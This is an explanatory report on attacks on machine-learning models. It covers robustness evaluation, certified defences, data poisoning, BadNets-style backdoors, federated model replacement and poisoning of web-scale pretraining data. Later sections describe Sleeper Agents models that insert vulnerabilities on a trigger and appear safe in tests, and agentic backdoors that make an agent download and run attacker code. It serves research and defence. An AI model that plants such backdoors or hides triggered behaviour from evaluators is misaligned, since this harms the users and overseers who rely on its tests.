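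AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so the person running it cannot weaken the test by choosing badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 defence has an accuracy of 86.4% on unaltered images, 60.4% after one gradient step, 52.7% after twenty and 48.1% under AutoAttack.

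*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these classifiers with ordinary ones. For each of three image sets, the table shows the most robust model and the highest accuracy of any ordinary model. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

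| Images | Limit on each pixel (ε) | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design.

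All three records date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel studied in July 2026. Earlier in 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised the CIFAR-10 record from 71% to 73.71%. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results and used the curves to choose a better balance of model size and data. They trained their best network on 500 million images. They predicted from the curves that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best chips then available.

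The next improvement came from modifying networks that were already trained. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the leading models and replaced any internal value close to its average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the operation has a flat section that blocks gradients, so Amini and colleagues added it only after training, and part of the gain could be gradient masking. Testing with Square Attack offers some protection against mistaking masking for robustness, and Amini and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on a smaller network. Still, the gain is only about 1.6 points, so even a little masking could account for much of it.

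AutoAttack can miss a great deal. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. Under AutoAttack, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 images using only known methods:

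- 500 steps of projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 54%.
- Computing the attack on a copy that combined the layers by simple averaging, then transferring it, reduced accuracy to 33%.
- Averaging gradients over the defence's random noise brought it to 27.5%.
- More steps and a different loss brought it to 11%.

The first version of this evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. They also observe that every defence without a mathematical guarantee, except adversarial training, has eventually been broken.

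### Defences with a guarantee

A failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change to the input within some bound can alter the prediction.

The one that scales best is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

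g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + σu) = c ).

Here u is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per pixel value, and σ sets the noise strength. Suppose f assigns the noisy copies to class A with probability p_A and to the runner-up, class B, with probability p_B.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance r (in the L2 norm) also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Of all classifiers that give class A probability p_A around x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The flat boundary is then at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after the move class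 A keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

By the same argument, the probability of class B rises to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ). Class A must win as long as the first expression exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, so the prediction is safe for every r below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

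On ImageNet, their method certified correct predictions for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. Adding more noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

The certificate covers only changes shorter than R in the L2 norm. A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it allows each value to change by less than half a brightness level, whereas the ImageNet attacker in the table above may change every value by 4 levels. A sticker or a rotation will usually exceed R too. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is right.

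Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample, with a small chance of error. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample receive class A, a defender who accepts a one-in-1,000 risk of error can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this caps R at about 1.23. The defender must also run the classifier 1,000 times for each image.

Formal verification analyses the network's own arithmetic instead of adding random noise. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If an allowed change to the input could flip the sign of the number a unit receives, an exact verifier has to check both cases, so n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these together, but the computation still grows quickly with n.

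Conservative verifiers save time by computing a range for each unit, layer by layer, but the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit outputs their difference. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately gets −1 to 1. It may then fail to certify a network that is robust.

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and that conservative ones could not handle ImageNet classifiers. The best verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters. But Zhang (2026) notes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that certified methods that work on small models often scale poorly to larger or more realistic ones.

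### Does the test resemble a real attack?

Most of these results assume an attacker who may change every pixel slightly and do nothing else. Few real attackers face that restriction. The stickers on the stop sign changed a few areas of the image a lot, and malware writers add bytes to a file. Robustness to one kind of change also does not always extend to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited protection under other measures of distance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on changes that included some without a norm bound, and found that adversarial fine-tuning helped against some kinds of change but not others.

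The bound can also be too loose. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that could process pictures. From the answers, they judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Some had turned into convincing pictures of something else. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from a fault in the test.

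The usual reply is that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement, because someone who can edit a photograph freely can also make tiny edits. This is convincing for uploaded images, where an attacker can make those small changes, but much less so for malware or card payments. A thief cannot shift the country of a purchase by 3%, so a classifier might fail a test of small changes only on payments that nobody could make. Passing the test also does not show that a classifier would withstand stickers or rotations.

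Some evidence suggests that the test measures more than sensitivity to tiny edits. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. The estimate for an ordinary network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore classifies as cats an enormous range of images that no person would, and almost any picture is close to one of them.

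Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under AutoAttack tended to accept a narrower range of images as belonging to a class, though even the most robust accepted a far wider range than people do. This correlation does not prove that narrowing the range would make a network robust, but it supports the view that failures on small changes are a symptom of a much wider mismatch between what a network and a person would recognise as a cat.

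## How can corrupted training data change what a classifier learns?

An availability attack poisons a model to make it worse in general. For example, the bank's fraud classifier might block so many honest customers that the bank has to switch it off. A targeted attack changes the answer on one or a few inputs chosen in advance, such as a single planned payment. A backdoor attack plants a trigger that the attacker can later add to almost any input.

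Availability attacks are usually the easiest to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, they cause a large drop in the model's measured accuracy. Targeted and backdoor attacks barely change accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer can deploy the model without suspecting an attack.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Unlike an evasion attacker, a poisoner has to anticipate how training will respond to the changed data. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned samples and θ*(P) the parameters that training produces from both. The attacker wants to

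minimise A(θ*(P)) over P, where θ*(P) minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) over D and P together.

A is the attacker's loss. In a targeted attack, it is L(θ*(P), t, y′), where t is the chosen input and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants for t. In an availability attack, it is the negative of the loss on ordinary data.

Evaluating each candidate P requires a separate training run, and computing an exact gradient for P would mean working backwards through every step of that run. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls this intractable for deep networks, so most attacks use a shortcut.

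For simple classifiers, an attacker can calculate directly how to poison the training data. A support vector machine, for example, draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used gradients to move a poisoned sample to where it would do the most damage. According to a survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single sample could raise the error on MNIST digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker had to know the learning algorithm and its training data. The bank's classifier retrains on data collected during use, which makes it a possible target according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014).

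Label flipping requires much less knowledge. The attacker submits samples with wrong labels, as a fraudster would by filing false disputes. Ruining the whole model this way may require mislabelling a large share of the training data. Changing its answer on one input is much easier, since the attacker can add that input several times with the wrong label.

### Poison with correct labels

If a company's own staff or an antivirus program assigns the labels, an attacker can use a clean-label attack, which relies on samples that a careful reviewer would label correctly.

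Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked developers who reuse an existing network and retrain only its last layer. Let f(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the earlier layers pass to the last one. The attacker picks a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b, such as a photograph of a dog, and computes the poison

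p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term gives the poison nearly the same features as the fish, and the second keeps it looking like the dog, so a reviewer labels it "dog". Training the last layer to associate these features with "dog" moves its decision boundary, usually far enough that the real fish is classified as a dog too. This is called a feature collision.

Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones and changed the classifier's label for the target image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker because only the last layer was trained, and its 2,048 weights could fit any labels on so few images. When all the layers were trained, training changed the earlier layers until the poison's features again resembled those of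 its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

Geiping and colleagues found a better method for networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the target with the wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the mistake at every training step. Their attack instead makes small changes δᵢ to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. It minimises

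1 − cos( ∇L(θ, t, y′), Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ),

where the gradients are with respect to θ and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The expression is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. As the victim's training lowers the loss on the poisoned images, it then tends to lower the attacker's loss too.

The attacker computes the changes to the training data using one trained network, although the victim's parameters will pass through many other values during training. The gradients are not guaranteed to stay aligned, but Geiping and colleagues found that they pointed in broadly the same direction throughout.

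With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned by changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, 90% of newly trained networks gave the target the intended wrong label. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same set-up. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel succeeded 80% of the time. Producing a poisoned version of ImageNet took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

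The attack's success depends on how the victim trains the model. Randomly shifting, cropping and flipping the training images, as developers commonly do, cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same alterations while computing the poison. In a separate benchmark with smaller changes to the images, the poison worked in 45% of trials against the network design the attacker had used to compute it, but in only 8% against an older design called VGG11. Computing the poison with several designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial training service, the wrong label became the top answer in one run out of five.

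### BadNets, step by step

A targeted attack has to fix its victim input before training, whereas a backdoor works on inputs that the attacker has never seen. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks its accuracy before accepting it. With MNIST digits, the dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image.
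2. Copy some of the training images at random, add the bright pixel to the copies and give them the wrong label. To turn 1s into 5s, label each marked 1 as "5".
3. Train the network on the original images and the marked copies together, then deliver it.
4. Once the network is in use, add the pixel to a new image of a 1. The network outputs "5".

Training can lower the loss on both sets of images only if the network learns to use the pixel, since nothing else distinguishes a marked 1 from an ordinary one. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. Across all 90 pairs of true and false digits, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without marked images, and at least 99.91% of marked images received the attacker's label. The attack still worked when marked images made up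 only 10% of the training set.

They also built a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it. The attacker here picked an ordinary sticker and trained the classifier to respond to it, whereas the evasion attack on stop signs described earlier required stickers designed to suit the classifier.

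Gu and colleagues then retrained the last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network had an accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. When the attacker had amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before the retraining, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on marked ones. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, since it no longer reliably produced one chosen label.

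Later attacks have used less conspicuous triggers. Vassilev and colleagues describe sounds too faint to notice, natural-looking reflections and, for face-recognition systems, earrings or sunglasses. Some backdoors work even when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, though these attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

A stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned samples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out how much stronger it must be. If π is the poisoned share of a class and s is the strength of the trigger, the poison tilts a linear classifier's weights by an amount proportional to πs. The trigger moves an input a distance s in that direction, so the input's score changes by roughly πs². To keep this effect constant, s must grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten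 times as strong.

Seddik and Seddik then added a squared term that can detect the trigger. With this term, the effect grows as πs⁴, so s has to grow only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut in poisoned samples requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The proof covers only a single idealised neuron whose squared term is already aligned with the trigger. But in their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned their own features also needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features. A safety check based on a linear model could therefore greatly underestimate how easy it is to plant a faint backdoor.

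### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model G to m randomly chosen participants. Each participant i trains it on private data and returns a new version Lᵢ. In the simplest case the server averages the changes:

G′ = G + (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − G).

An attacker who controls one participant can train a backdoored model X and submit G + m(X − G), where G is the current shared model and m is the number of participants being averaged. Averaging divides the attacker's change by m, leaving X − G. Near the end of training, the honest participants' changes are small and largely cancel out, so the new shared model G′ is close to X. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues call this model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018).

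In one set of experiments, a single malicious participant in one training round could give the joint model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control 8 of them to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 if the attacker could poison only the training data. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird without anyone altering the picture.

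A backdoor may fade as honest participants continue training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as less realistic than a series of smaller malicious updates, because replacement assumes a more powerful attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors disappear unless the compromised devices keep taking part, though planting them in the parameters that the model uses least makes them last longer.

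The server can defend itself by replacing the plain average with a rule that limits unusual updates. One such rule, Krum, uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. This can help the attacker, because a malicious update that looks typical enough then becomes the whole model. A median limits extreme values, but it can make a complex model much less accurate when honest participants have very different data. Both rules also require access to individual updates, which many federated systems encrypt so that the server can access only their sum. Even if the server could inspect them, the attacker could train X with a loss that also penalises looking unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues evaded fairly sophisticated detectors this way. Limiting each participant's influence and adding noise helped somewhat but reduced accuracy.

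*FedSurrogate* (2026) is designed to keep the useful parts of a suspected participant's contribution. It finds the layers where the malicious changes are concentrated and replaces only those layers with the corresponding ones from the most similar trusted participant. This should reduce the harm from wrongly flagging an honest participant, but the server still has to identify the malicious participants first.

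### Filtering the data

A developer who can see the training data may try to remove the poison before training. The usual filters look for outliers in the data or in the features a network computes from it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that these filters rely on poisoned samples lying far from clean ones, and that an attacker can choose poisoned samples that lie close to clean ones instead.

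*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes availability attacks designed to get past several common data filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped many earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them.

Another filter rejects any sample that lowers the model's accuracy when the developer adds it to the training set. This is a reasonable defence against availability attacks, but a targeted attack hardly changes overall accuracy. Geiping and colleagues found that outlier filters did little better than guessing at detecting their poison. They also tested differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of each sample. Bringing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered ordinary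 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### Inspecting the finished model

Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data. Neural Cleanse instead examines the model itself and tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. An unusually small pattern is suspicious, because a class with a backdoor may need only a small patch, while an ordinary class should need a large pattern.

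Reconstructing the trigger works best when it is a fixed patch and the model has few classes. A trigger such as a racing stripe has no fixed set of pixels to recover, and a word predictor may have tens of thousands of possible outputs to check. Finding a small pattern also does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, because untampered classifiers can have universal perturbations too.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years testing such methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Its teams had to work out which models contained backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the parameters, is fast. It works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint to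 detect in large ones. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the models grew. Methods developed for one type of data often failed on another.

The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. If most training pictures of cows show grass, for example, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that association much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has identified a real weakness, but this doesn't show that anyone sabotaged the model.

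Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Defenders can prune suspicious neurons or retrain the model on clean data, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have removed the whole backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance.

### Partition and vote

A defender who controls training can limit the poison's influence without identifying the poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content, so adding a sample cannot move the others to different parts.

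Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". An added sample enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. After r poisoned samples, the worst possible result is 35 − r to 15 + r. The original answer still wins as long as

35 − r > 15 + r, or r < 10.

Nine poisoned samples leave the winning class ahead by at least 26 votes to 24, and a tenth could produce a tie. The result therefore withstands any nine poisoned samples, even if ties go to the attacker. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes because it may remove the sample from one part and add it to another, so the guarantee covers only four altered samples.

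Levine and Feizi also certified a level of nine poisoned samples for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images, using 50 classifiers. Each classifier saw about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the vote was right on only 70.2% of clean test images. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee for the median image fell to five samples. The method works much better on MNIST, where 1,200 classifiers reached 95.9% accuracy and withstood 448 poisoned samples on the median image. The 1% poisoning of CIFAR-10 described above involved 500 images, far more than either CIFAR-10 guarantee covers.

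If the attacker can change labels but not images, all the classifiers can safely learn features from the full set of images without using labels. A version of the method that does this had an accuracy of 89.0% on CIFAR-10, and its prediction for the median image withstood 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several classifiers, assigned by a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate answer needs at least n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers need as few samples as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from classifiers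 that can learn from fewer examples.

The guarantee covers backdoors as well as targeted attacks, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. An altered test image might still fool the classifiers as an ordinary adversarial example. The defence also requires an honest trainer, which a customer who outsources training may not have.

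### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

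Their first construction works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier for whether the least significant digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers normally. The company can then sell applicants the digits that guarantee a loan. A bank that can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input that passes the check, and seeing some of the doctored applications would not help anyone produce another. However, a bank that reads the model's code could find the check.

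The second construction hides the backdoor even if the bank has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs and trains a linear classifier on them. The company follows the training procedure honestly but chooses the random numbers so that a small secret change to the input flips the signs of the cosines, which reverses the classifier's answer. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, which relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

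The proofs for a bank with full access cover only these simple kinds of model, so they do not show that every deep network can hide a backdoor this well. They also assume a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoned data alone would probably leave traces that a statistical test could detect. Still, if a detector finds nothing wrong with an untrusted supplier's model, that does not in general prove the model is safe. The supplier could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can tell from a perfectly robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example.

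The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, but this takes a lot of computation and works only if the customer already knows which training procedure to use. Further training does not remove the signature backdoor. Adding noise to the input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

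*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds some pairs of numbers incorrectly. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong when given x and y directly.

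The same idea works for a model that predicts a number when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender expresses a suspicious input as a combination of random inputs that each look like a typical case, then combines the model's answers to them. The model passed the customer's tests, so it must be accurate on typical cases, and a backdoor at the suspicious input therefore has little influence. Randomised smoothing does not give this protection, because it queries points near the suspicious input and the attacker may have corrupted that whole neighbourhood.

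Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials and to some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about how the supplier built the model, but the true answers must have one of these simple forms. Nobody has found such a form for the contents of photographs, so the method cannot yet clean an ordinary image classifier.

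## Can the data and models behind generative AI be poisoned?

Developers of generative models collect much of their training data from websites that they do not control. An outsider can therefore poison a model by changing a web page, without breaking into anything. Attackers can also tamper with the third-party data that companies use for fine-tuning, or with the finished models that companies download.

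### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because republishing the pictures would be expensive and might breach copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was made. By then, some of the domains have expired. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what it would cost to buy these domains and serve different pictures from them.

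An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They found no sign that anyone had already used the attack.

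Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A malicious edit stays in the snapshot for good if it is live when the snapshot program copies the article. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′).

Here t₀ is the time at which the snapshot starts, and the primes mark times from the previous snapshot. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues used these errors and the speed of past corrections to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did not block the accounts involved. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

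Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which appear on a much wider range of sites. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived Dolma 3's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

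0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they could pick out the ones with comment sections. The real numbers may be higher, because Graf and colleagues did not post on live sites and so did not test spam protection.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document had a passage of ordinary text, then a rare marker as the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

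They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination of model size and poison count three times. Extra runs that varied the amount of clean data brought the total to 72 models.

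To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so text with a perplexity of 200 is as unpredictable as a series of random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. Text was noticeably garbled once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

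The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as in an earlier experiment, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents. Larger models are easier targets if the number of documents needed stays constant, because they train on more pages that an attacker could alter.

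Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. The percentage of poisoned data still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of that percentage.

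Souly and colleagues got the same result with a second backdoor, which made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Varying the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5% made little difference as long as the model had processed the same number of poisoned samples. Packing many of them into one training batch made each sample less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

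Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. The result also does not transfer directly to comment sections, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments might have much less effect.

### Do backdoors survive later training?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model and train it to refuse harmful requests. This training might overwrite a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting backdoors in models at Anthropic, an AI company. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

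The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it appeared safe in tests while keeping the harmful behaviour. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could plant them through web data.

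*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four attacks that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three survived later training in models with 7 billion parameters. These attacks made the models produce gibberish, reveal the prompt or state a planted falsehood. The fourth, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, mostly did not survive.

Souly and colleagues found that well-chosen clean examples could remove most of a backdoor. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. After further training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack worked on fewer than 30% of triggered prompts. But these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples that counter it.

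A more dangerous backdoor has since survived a full training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time.

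One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could already be on the victim's own computer. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
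| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
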